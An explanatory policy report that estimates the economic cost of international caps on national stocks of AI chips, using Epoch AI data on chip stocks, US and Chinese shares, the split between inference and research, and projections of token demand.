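# The economic cost of capping national stocks of AI chips

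## Why a limit on AI chips also limits AI use

A cap on national stocks of AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. Governments would agree on how much AI computing hardware each country may hold, and inspectors would check the count. Supporters hope to limit the development of AI systems that could escape human control or give one state a sudden military lead. But the chips that a laboratory would use to develop such a system also run the chatbots and coding assistants that people already pay for, so a cap can limit those services too.

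No agreement between states currently caps national stocks of AI chips. In September 2026, President Trump rejected even a slowdown of AI development, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Existing numerical limits are one-sided. A US regulation caps the volume of each chip product that exporters may ship to China, but does not limit the American stock. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has called the regulation incoherent.

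### Training and inference

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations, such as an Nvidia data-center GPU or a Google TPU. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and producing an answer means multiplying them by numbers that represent the text. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure their combined capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A country's installed stock is the total capacity of the accelerators it has at a given time, measured in H100-equivalents.

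Training sets a model's weights. The model reads text and predicts each next token (a token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, roughly three quarters of an English word). The software measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter it, and adjusts the weights, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, without changing the weights. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six, which are the same two plus four to calculate the corrections. Inference is therefore the first third of the training calculation for each token, and a chip that does one well can usually do the other.

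Training and inference differ more in how the chips communicate. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to keep exchanging corrections, while a group of chips answering customers only takes in questions and sends out text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest that operators could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and a link to the outside too slow for training traffic. They think small changes to existing technology would be enough, though they also list progress in training across many separate sites among the main difficulties for verification. They include inference-only chips among the things to start developing early. Without such barriers, an owner can move most accelerators from serving customers to research by changing the software.

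Inference also includes more than commercial use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) separates external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference, which includes testing new models, running coding agents for the company's own staff and generating the practice attempts that a model learns from by trial and error. Most internal inference belongs to research compute, which means the chips used for training, experiments and other model development, including inference done for those purposes.

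### Stock caps and use-based limits

A stock cap is an agreed limit on a country's installed stock of AI chips, whatever the chips are used for. For example, a treaty could let the United States and China each hold at most 10 million H100-equivalents. The cap limits total computing capacity, so the number of chips it allows depends on the chip model. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives a small-scale example in which a cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s or sixteen of Nvidia's older A100s.

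A use-based limit restricts what chips may be used for without limiting their number. Larsen and Dean propose one under which AI companies would use no more than a set share of their computing capacity, perhaps 15%, to make models more capable, and outside auditors would check the accounts. In their illustration of a milder setting, a hypothetical company cuts that work from 64% of its capacity to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%, while keeping the same number of chips. A stock cap does not by itself free up capacity for customers in this way.

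### The case for counting chips

One reason to limit chips, even though this also limits AI use, is that governments that distrust each other need a way to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that the United States and China could each verify for themselves. The researchers think this is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

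The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that governments can withhold chips because they are physical, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. Large clusters are also hard to hide, their capacity is measurable, and one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that elsewhere in the supply chain, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It concludes that governments could monitor production and, in the worst case, stop it.

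Inspecting what chips are used for is harder than counting them. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors can count chips by visiting a data center, tallying the hardware and leaving cameras to make sure none of it is removed. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors might measure power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart doubt this would reliably identify a job that a state was trying to disguise. Or inspectors might rerun a sample of the declared work, which requires a data center that both sides trust with their secrets. They would then have to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a violation.

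Ease of counting does not settle the matter, though, because a use-based limit needs the count as well. An inspector who does not know that a chip exists cannot check what it is doing. What a ceiling adds is a bound on the damage if a state breaks the agreement. The most calculation a country can do in a given period is

operations = installed stock × speed per unit × share of that speed achieved × time.

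One million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the same amount of hardware could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Ten million units could do ten times as much. A limit only on how chips are used would leave this capacity in place, because every chip used to serve customers would become available for training as soon as the agreement failed.

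The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China regulate AI together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments direct the few chip factories to supply only licensed customers. All chips go into data centers that both sides can audit, and companies continue to use AI there for business. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's writers calls the chips that accumulate during such a deal "dry tinder" and cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

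A larger stock of chips is also harder to check. To rule out a hidden project of 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 90% of capacity in a stock of one million, and 99.5% in a stock of 20 million.

The same author nevertheless wants more chips while the deal lasts, because extra capacity lets developers use safer methods that are less efficient with computation, and because hardware is easier to guard than secret algorithms. To reduce the risk from the extra chips, the author proposes building the new American data centers in Mongolia and the new Chinese ones in Canada, where neither owner could defend them for long and each would destroy its own on leaving. The author guesses that a slowdown enforced by harsh uniform caps on computation, with no exception for safety research, would have a 50% chance of leading to a great future, compared with 95% for a well-executed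 Plan A and 20% for no slowdown. The objection to uniform caps does not depend on these guesses, but neither does the appeal of a simple ceiling, which would not require any government to put its most valuable hardware within a rival's reach.

A cap on chips limits computation, but better algorithms get more out of each computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined how much hardware past algorithmic improvements had needed and found that a limit of eight H100s per developer would have ruled out only about half of them. A chip cap therefore limits AI use less over time, even if the chip count stays exact.

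### The chips that serve customers

A cap on a country's stock of AI chips counts all of them, whoever uses them and for whatever purpose. By Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its computing capacity about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most computing capacity together used less than half of the world's operating stock at the end of 2025. Cloud customers and smaller developers used much of the rest, as did the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements at companies such as Meta.

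If negotiators exempted the chips that serve customers, and those chips could also train models, the cap would no longer limit the computing power available for training, which was its purpose.

A cap on AI chips does not determine whether research or customers lose computing capacity. Suppose a country would have held 12 million H100-equivalents, with six million for research and six million for customers, but a cap limits it to nine million. If the chips' owners protect research, customers lose half their supply and development continues as before. If they protect customers, research loses half its supply. Companies in a close race have reason to protect research, while companies that need revenue to pay for their data centers have reason to protect customers. A state that broke the agreement would have nine million H100-equivalents available either way, but the economic cost and the effect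 on the pace of research would differ greatly.

A data center serving foreign customers counts toward its host country's cap, so exporting cloud services leaves less capacity for use at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can escape location-based controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. If only some countries sign, part of the lost use will move to the others.

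### Four forms of cap

A "cap" can mean a freeze at the present stock, a ceiling above it, a reduction below it, or a limit on how many chips factories may make each year. How much these differ depends on how fast the stock would otherwise grow. Epoch AI estimates that the worldwide stock tripled in 2025. The table sets the starting stock at 100, assumes that the uncapped stock triples each year, and ignores chip retirements. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, since Epoch AI stresses that rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed after 2026.

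| Rule | At the start | After one year | After two years | Shortfall after two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No cap | 100 | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| Freeze | 100 | 100 | 100 | 800 |
| Ceiling at three times the present stock | 100 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Reduction by half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 850 |
| Production held at the previous year's level | 100 | 167 | 233 | 667 |

A freeze lets current users keep the computing capacity they have. Its cost is the growth it prevents, starting immediately. Owners could still save electricity by replacing old chips with newer ones of equal total capacity. But companies will have already ordered chips and started buildings for a larger stock, and much of that spending becomes stranded investment, which means the new rule keeps it from earning its expected return.

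A cap set above a country's present stock of chips leaves headroom for growth. The cap costs little until it binds, that is, until the country would otherwise hold more chips than it allows. If the stock triples every year, even a cap at ten times the present stock would bind in just over two years. Investors would anticipate this, and some would cancel projects well before the stock reached the cap, while others might hurry to use the remaining headroom. More headroom also weakens the security bound that the cap provides.

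A reduction is the only form of cap that requires switching off working chips. Existing services shrink, and owners lose income from equipment they have already paid for. After two years of fast growth, the shortfall is not much worse than under a freeze, so most of the extra harm comes at the beginning. Governments could end up imposing a reduction without planning to. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that if countries reached an international deal before anyone had prepared ways to verify it, each might have to shut down most of its GPUs for a time.

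A limit on chip production leaves every existing chip running and lets the stock keep growing, but more slowly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes national quotas and licences for makers of high-performance chips, modelled on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances and on OPEC's coordination of oil output. With a constant quota and chips that last five years, the stock would eventually level off at about five years' production. If the quota counted chips instead of capacity, the stock's capacity would keep rising as designs improved. Koopmanschap and Barten found caps on chip production in two of the eight treaty proposals they compared. A production cap would raise the value of chips already installed. Countries that had not yet built their data centers would pay the owners of those chips a scarcity rent, the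 extra income that holders of a limited good receive because its price has risen.

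## Counting the chips and finding out what they do

Negotiators need to know a country's present stock of AI chips to set a cap at half or twice that level. To estimate what the cap would cost, they also need to know how much of that stock serves customers. Chip owners rarely publish either number. The most detailed public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, which derives them from company accounts, customs records and power figures.

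### Choosing a unit

A cap could limit the number of chips, the operations they can perform each second, the speed at which they read memory, or the electricity they draw. Owners replace their chips every few years, and each type of cap would let them gain capacity in a different way when they do. The table compares six chips using Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Rated power (watts) | H100-equivalents per kilowatt |
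|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 400 | 0.8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 400 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 700 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.53 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 960 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 700 | 1.1 |

A limit on the number of chips is the easiest kind to inspect but also the easiest to get around. A country at its limit could replace every H100 with a B200 and have two and a half times the capacity. Replacing H20s, a slow model that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, would multiply capacity by 17. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s through 2025, with the combined capacity of about 90,000 B200s. The mix of chips can also change within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total capacity shipped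 doubled because the newer ones were more powerful.

Limiting operations per second removes this loophole, which is why the cap uses H100-equivalents. But chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the unit has to specify how long the numbers are. The figure of 990 trillion operations a second for the H100 is for 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 8-bit numbers, with which an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second. The two definitions agree for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A chip that is no faster with 8-bit numbers counts for half as much under the 8-bit definition.

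Manufacturers will have a reason to improve whatever the unit leaves out. Nvidia's B300 has more memory than the B200 and is faster at 4-bit calculations, but both count as 2.53 H100-equivalents on the 8-bit measure. Epoch AI prices the B200 at $37,000 and the B300 at $43,000, so buyers seem to be paying for something the unit doesn't measure.

A count in H100-equivalents leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, among other things. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights, and when it serves only a few users at once, it spends more time reading them than multiplying. Nvidia rates the H20's memory at 4 terabytes a second and the H100's at 3.35, so the H20 reads memory faster even though it has only 15% of the H100's calculating capacity. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so an owner at the cap could swap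 H100s for H200s and gain 43% in bandwidth without using more quota. The gap between calculation and useful inference is already large. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A cap on total memory bandwidth would limit inference more closely but training less. In training, a chip processes many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. A country under a bandwidth cap could therefore build up its training capacity by buying chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory.

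Inspectors can check electrical power at the grid connection, but a power cap would let a country add computing capacity by switching to more efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supports about 690 H100s with their servers, or newer GB200 hardware with the capacity of about 1,210 H100s. Upgrading from H100s to GB200s would therefore raise capacity by 76% within the same cap.

A treaty would also have to specify where to measure the power. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but the chip and its share of the server and networking equipment need about 1,450 watts, and cooling and other building loads multiply that by 1.1 to 1.7. OpenAI reported that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 without saying which of these measures it meant. Epoch AI thinks it meant the computing equipment alone, which implies about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. If the figure included cooling, the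 estimate would fall to just over a million.

Operations per second at a stated precision is the best of the four measures for a cap meant to limit training. The treaty would need a conversion table, updated whenever a manufacturer releases a new chip, and inspectors could use power as a rough check on declared totals. Owners would still gain bandwidth as they upgraded. Negotiators could probably tolerate this, because the extra bandwidth helps inference more than large training runs, but they should not treat it as harmless, since developers now also use a lot of inference in research.

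### Whose quota a chip uses

A data center in Malaysia with 100,000 H100-equivalents might belong to an American cloud company and serve customers in Japan. Its chips could count against the quota of any of the three countries. Epoch AI keeps separate databases of where chips go, who owns them and which developers use them, and the answers can differ a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run models on. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

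Counting chips against the quota of the customers' country would match the quota to the economic benefit, but the same chips may serve Japan and Brazil at different times of the day. It is also unclear who the user is when a cloud company sells access to another firm's model. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on its partners' clouds and books all the revenue from them. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting, and estimates that the choice of which company to assign these chips to can change a developer's measured computing capacity by 10% to 25%.

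Counting chips toward the cap of the owner's country would be simple using company accounts, but companies could easily evade the rule. The American company could sell the chips to a Singaporean subsidiary and rent them back. Ownership also does not guarantee control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither having the headquarters nor hosting the activity gives a government control on its own.

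The definition of installed stock assigns chips to countries by location, which is the best default. Malaysia can admit inspectors to the building, cut off its electricity or seize the chips. If the agreement broke down, this physical control would matter more than legal title held in California. An inspector can also verify a chip's location without reading contracts or monitoring customers.

The rule has two weaknesses. Malaysia might charge the data center for using its quota or refuse to host it, and American companies could move chips to countries that had not signed the agreement. To prevent the second problem, the agreement could count chips in those countries toward the quota of the owner's home country. Plan A's proposal to build American data centers in Mongolia would also need an exception, because those chips would otherwise use Mongolia's quota. Each chip should still count exactly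 once, or the national totals will not add up to the world stock.

### The size of the world stock

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates quarterly unit sales of each chip model from earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It then multiplies the number sold by that model's computing capacity. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s in the third quarter of 2025, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, those chips add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents to the stock.

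Adding up all models and quarters gives about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* had reported a smaller stock of more than 15 million, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's data then lacked much of the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia's latest accounts ended in late October and Broadcom's in early November.

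The uncertainty is greatest for Chinese chips. Epoch AI can estimate the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue, but it has no such model for Huawei and advises readers not to take its Huawei ranges too literally.

Some of the chips sold were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates the operating stock by assuming a delay between sale and use. With a delay of one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. With two quarters, it was about 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server maker takes the chips, well before they reach a data center.

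The difference of 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents matters for a treaty. An uninstalled chip provides no services, so an estimate of the services a cap would interrupt should exclude it. But its owner could start using it within weeks, so it should count toward the cap. If negotiators based a freeze on the operating stock but inspectors counted every chip, owners would be over the limit on the first day.

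Epoch AI can check parts of its work against different evidence. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, power figures imply 1.74 million H100-equivalents and cloud spending implies 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods give 384,000 and 506,000, a wider gap but the same order of magnitude. These checks cover only one developer and share some data on chips and prices with the world estimate, so they don't validate the whole count.

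The stock has grown a lot since then. In its latest analysis, Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its earlier figure of 3.3-fold (90% range 2.7 to 4.1) covered the period from 2022 and so included a surge in 2023, when additions grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026.

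A rough extrapolation puts the world's stock at a little over 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, manufacturers sold about 13 million that year. Selling two and a half times as many in 2026 would add about 33 million. By then, a freeze at the end-of-2025 level would require the world to switch off more than half its chips.

Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count, because sales have grown so fast that retirements hardly affect the total. Under a freeze, retirements would matter because each one would make room for a new chip, so inspectors would have to verify that owners had scrapped the old chips.

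### The American and Chinese shares

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Epoch AI uses this bottleneck and customs records to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, about 72% of computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the United States' share of new capacity at 78% in the first half of 2026 and China's share of the world's AI chips, by number, at about 18%. China's chips are slower on average, so its stock would look almost twice as large under a cap on chip numbers as under a cap on capacity.

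These shares of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 come to about 14 million for the United States and about 2 million for China. These figures are approximate because the shares include some sales from 2026. A cap of 10 million each would have required the United States to switch off about 30% of its stock while allowing China's to grow fivefold. If American buyers took 78% of a 33-million-unit increase in 2026, the American stock would now be around 40 million, and the same cap would require cutting it by three quarters.

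Other estimates agree on the US share of chips but agree less on China's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used a list of large computing clusters and found shares of about 75% for the United States and 15% for China. That method depends on finding each cluster, and Chinese owners disclose little. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

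The sales data allow another rough check. Nvidia's models made for China and Huawei's Ascend chips add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents through 2025. If China had two million, nearly half came from other sources, such as smaller Chinese manufacturers, ordinary Nvidia chips bought before the export rules, and smuggled chips. Alternatively, the 10% share may be too high for 2025.

Smuggled chips are hard to count but not negligible. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The missing $3 billion would have bought roughly 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. That is about 5% of the estimated Chinese stock, so it would hardly change an estimate of the economic cost.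 But it is also as large as the hidden project that inspectors would hope to rule out, so a count accurate enough to estimate the cost may still be useless for verification.

### How much of the stock serves customers

Many forecasts of AI's economic value assume that most chips now run finished models, which is called inference. Of two consulting firms, Deloitte puts inference at about two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, while McKinsey expects it to overtake training only by 2030. Developers' accounts are closer to McKinsey's view. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies. Two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

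| Company and period | Research compute | Inference for customers | Inference share of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI inferred Anthropic's figures from press reports, which gave revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. Serving customers therefore cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all of this cost as inference compute and the reported training expenses of $4.1 billion as research compute, which puts inference at about 40% of the total. Epoch AI calls this result somewhat speculative. If serving customers involved other costs, such as support staff, the true inference share was lower.

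Anthropic has since disclosed, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have served customers. The share spent on inference appears to have fallen even though Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast, because spending on research increased even more than spending on inference. The split may have changed again since then, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

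Some other published percentages about Anthropic measure different things. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute costs reached 58% of revenue in the third quarter, which compares spending with sales and doesn't measure how the chips were used. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to follow how developers allocate their compute. It estimated that in one week in July, safety work took about 6% and AI-driven research about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that these are shares of research compute, so they exclude inference for customers.

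Among frontier developers, the claim that most compute serves customers looks wrong for Anthropic and doubtful for OpenAI, which split its compute about evenly in 2025 and gave research a larger share in 2024. Deloitte could still be right, because its claim covers all AI chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of an operating stock of 16 million.

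The share of the whole stock used for inference depends on the other 62%. If the five developers used 40% of their compute for inference, everyone else would have to use about 83% of theirs for it to bring inference's share of the world's operating stock to two-thirds, or 56% to bring it to half. Both figures are plausible for a mixture of cloud customers, smaller developers and social media companies, and no public count shows which is closer.

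Recommender systems account for part of this uncertainty. They run inference but produce no text, so a survey of language models would leave them out. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half its AI chips for frontier AI and half for recommenders. If two million H100-equivalents worldwide were running recommenders, excluding them would reduce a two-thirds inference share to 62%. These chips earn a lot of money from advertising, so an estimate of a cap's cost has to include them.

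A much larger difference comes from training rollouts, the practice attempts that count as research compute even though generating them is inference. Suppose half of Anthropic's research compute in 2025 went to rollouts, coding agents for its staff and tests of new models. Inference for customers would still be 40% of total compute, but all inference, including the inference done for research, would be 70%.

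Spending is also a poor measure of capacity. In 2025, Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet by Epoch AI's central estimates it had 68% as many H100-equivalents at the end of the year. Its growth may have come late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. If a company trained on expensive chips and served customers on cheap ones, its accounts would understate the share of capacity that customers use.

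An AI developer's accounts can leave out the chips its customers use to run its models. The chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models may equal as much as 25% of OpenAI's own capacity, and they probably do not appear in OpenAI's figures. If half of OpenAI's own compute went to inference, adding these chips at the high estimate would raise the inference share to 60%.

Counting the operations that chips perform errs in the opposite direction and understates the share of capacity that serves customers. A chip serving customers often waits for its memory or the next request, so it completes fewer operations per hour than a chip in a training run. A cap removes the whole chip, including the time it spends waiting. The relevant share is therefore the fraction of all installed AI chip capacity that owners set aside for customers, counting rollouts as research and recommenders as commercial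 use.

Nobody has measured that share directly. Half is a reasonable central assumption for the end of 2025, and anything from 40% to two-thirds is defensible. The share could rise, since Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. The American stock was about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the range implies that between 6 and 10 million were serving customers or awaiting installation to do so.

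## Projecting demand for inference

To estimate when a cap on AI chips would bind, and how much use it would then prevent, negotiators must forecast demand for inference. Forecasters can extend the trend in the number of tokens that AI companies process, or multiply the likely number of users by the tokens each would use. They can also assume that AI will do some share of human work and calculate the tokens needed. All three methods estimate demand in tokens, which forecasters must then convert into chips.

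### What each method leaves out

Extrapolating from past token counts requires the fewest assumptions, because the counts are measured. But a count includes only the requests that a company served, so during a shortage it follows the supply of chips more closely than the demand for them. It also combines tokens from large and small models, and from paying and non-paying users.

Forecasting demand by counting users and tasks makes the assumptions visible, so critics can replace any of them. The least reliable assumption is how much inference each user consumes. Forecasters often estimate this from the few companies whose figures are public, and those companies tend to be heavy users. Forecasters also cannot include uses that nobody has invented yet.

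Estimating demand from the amount of human work AI might do suits long-range forecasts, but the result depends almost entirely on how many tokens a day's work takes. If AI did the daily work of 100 million people and needed 10 million tokens for each person's working day, it would process about 12 billion tokens a second, a little over twice the worldwide total that Sevilla cited in May 2026. The estimate would be 1.2 billion a second at 1 million tokens per working day and 116 billion at 100 million.

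Actual usage is a poor guide to how many tokens equal a day of human work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million each per day. If 10 million tokens equaled a day of human work, AI would have been doing the work of more than two extra people for every Meta employee, which is hard to believe. Estimating demand from human work also leaves out tasks that nobody would hire a person to do, such as summarizing every web search.

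### Token counts

Google publishes the longest series of token counts. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The last figure is about 1.2 billion tokens a second. Sevilla cites the research group Exponential View's estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

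Sevilla estimates that both series grow about tenfold a year. That rate is already too high for Google, whose own figures show growth slowing from 49-fold in the first year to sevenfold in the second.

Growth is slower still in a narrower series, which counts the tokens that outside developers and companies process by connecting their own software to Google's models. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported seven billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the later quarterly figures as more than 10 billion, 16 billion, 22 billion and, in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 32 billion. That is about 4.5-fold growth in a year. The latest quarterly increase was 40%, which would compound to 3.8-fold over a year.

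These customers accounted for about a quarter of Google's tokens in May. They mostly pay for what they use, so their tokens are better evidence of economic demand than the company-wide total. But Google could not serve everyone who wanted more. In July, Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google was still "supply constrained". The 4.5-fold growth is therefore a lower bound on how fast demand from these customers grew at Google's prices.

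### The engineer estimate

Sevilla also estimates what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as people at Meta or Apple do. Software engineers use AI more intensively than anyone else.

The low case starts from Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month. The high case starts from reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Sevilla assumes that coding uses 25 input tokens, which the model reads, for every output token it writes, and that 80% of the input is text the provider has already processed and charges less for. Under these assumptions, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens, plus the accompanying input, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The high case uses the Kimi figure.

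There were about 30 million software engineers in 2025. In a survey that year, 47% of developers said they used AI daily, which gives 14.1 million daily users.

| Step | Low case (Meta) | High case (Apple) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting figure | 24 million tokens per person per day | $300 per person per day |
| Conversion to output tokens | divide by 26 | $12 per million, input included |
| Output tokens per person per day | 0.9 million | 25 million |
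| Daily users | 14.1 million | 14.1 million |
| Output tokens per day | 13 trillion | 350 trillion |
| Output tokens per second | 150 million | 4.1 billion |

Sevilla, rounding along the way, gives a range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Estimates of the number of engineers run from 20 million to 50 million, which would widen the range to between 100 million and 6.8 billion.

The high case is an unrealistic estimate of demand at today's prices. If 14.1 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, they would spend more than $1 trillion a year. Google Cloud's total sales were $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). $300 a day is also the most that Apple lets some of its engineers spend, and most engineers in the world earn far less than Apple's.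 The low case, which would cost about $60 billion a year at Kimi's prices, is much more plausible. It may be too low for engineers, because Meta's average covers all employees, including lawyers and recruiters.

The estimate also covers only software engineers, and the 47% figure dates from mid-2025, before coding agents spread widely. The estimate is more useful as a measure of how much inference one profession could use than as a forecast of total demand.

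### Demand against capacity

On the supply side, Sevilla estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation at the end of 2025, could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second when running Kimi K2.6 on requests like those in the engineer estimate. Blackwells made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. That is close to the share that served customers, which was probably half, so Blackwells are a fair stand-in for the capacity serving customers. Sevilla expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year as owners install more and better chips.

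Even the high case was below 6 billion, so the engineer estimate does not show that demand had already passed supply. It could do so soon, depending on how fast demand grows:

years until demand equals capacity = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(annual growth in demand ÷ 3.4).

The table treats all the starting figures as if they were for the same date.

| Annual growth in demand | Starting from 4 billion tokens a second | Starting from 200 million |
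|---|---:|---:|
| 10-fold (Sevilla) | 5 months | 3 years |
| 7-fold (Google's total) | 7 months | 5 years |
| 4.5-fold (Google's outside customers) | 17 months | 12 years |

The estimated time until a shortage varies from five months to twelve years, so we cannot predict its start from the token data alone. At growth of 3.4-fold or less, demand would never catch up with supply.

### Converting tokens into chips

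Token counts grow faster than the need for chips, partly because most tokens are input. Input takes less work per token because a chip can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output one token at a time. An agent working on a large program may also resend the same files at every step. The count includes them each time, although the provider can reuse most of the earlier calculation.

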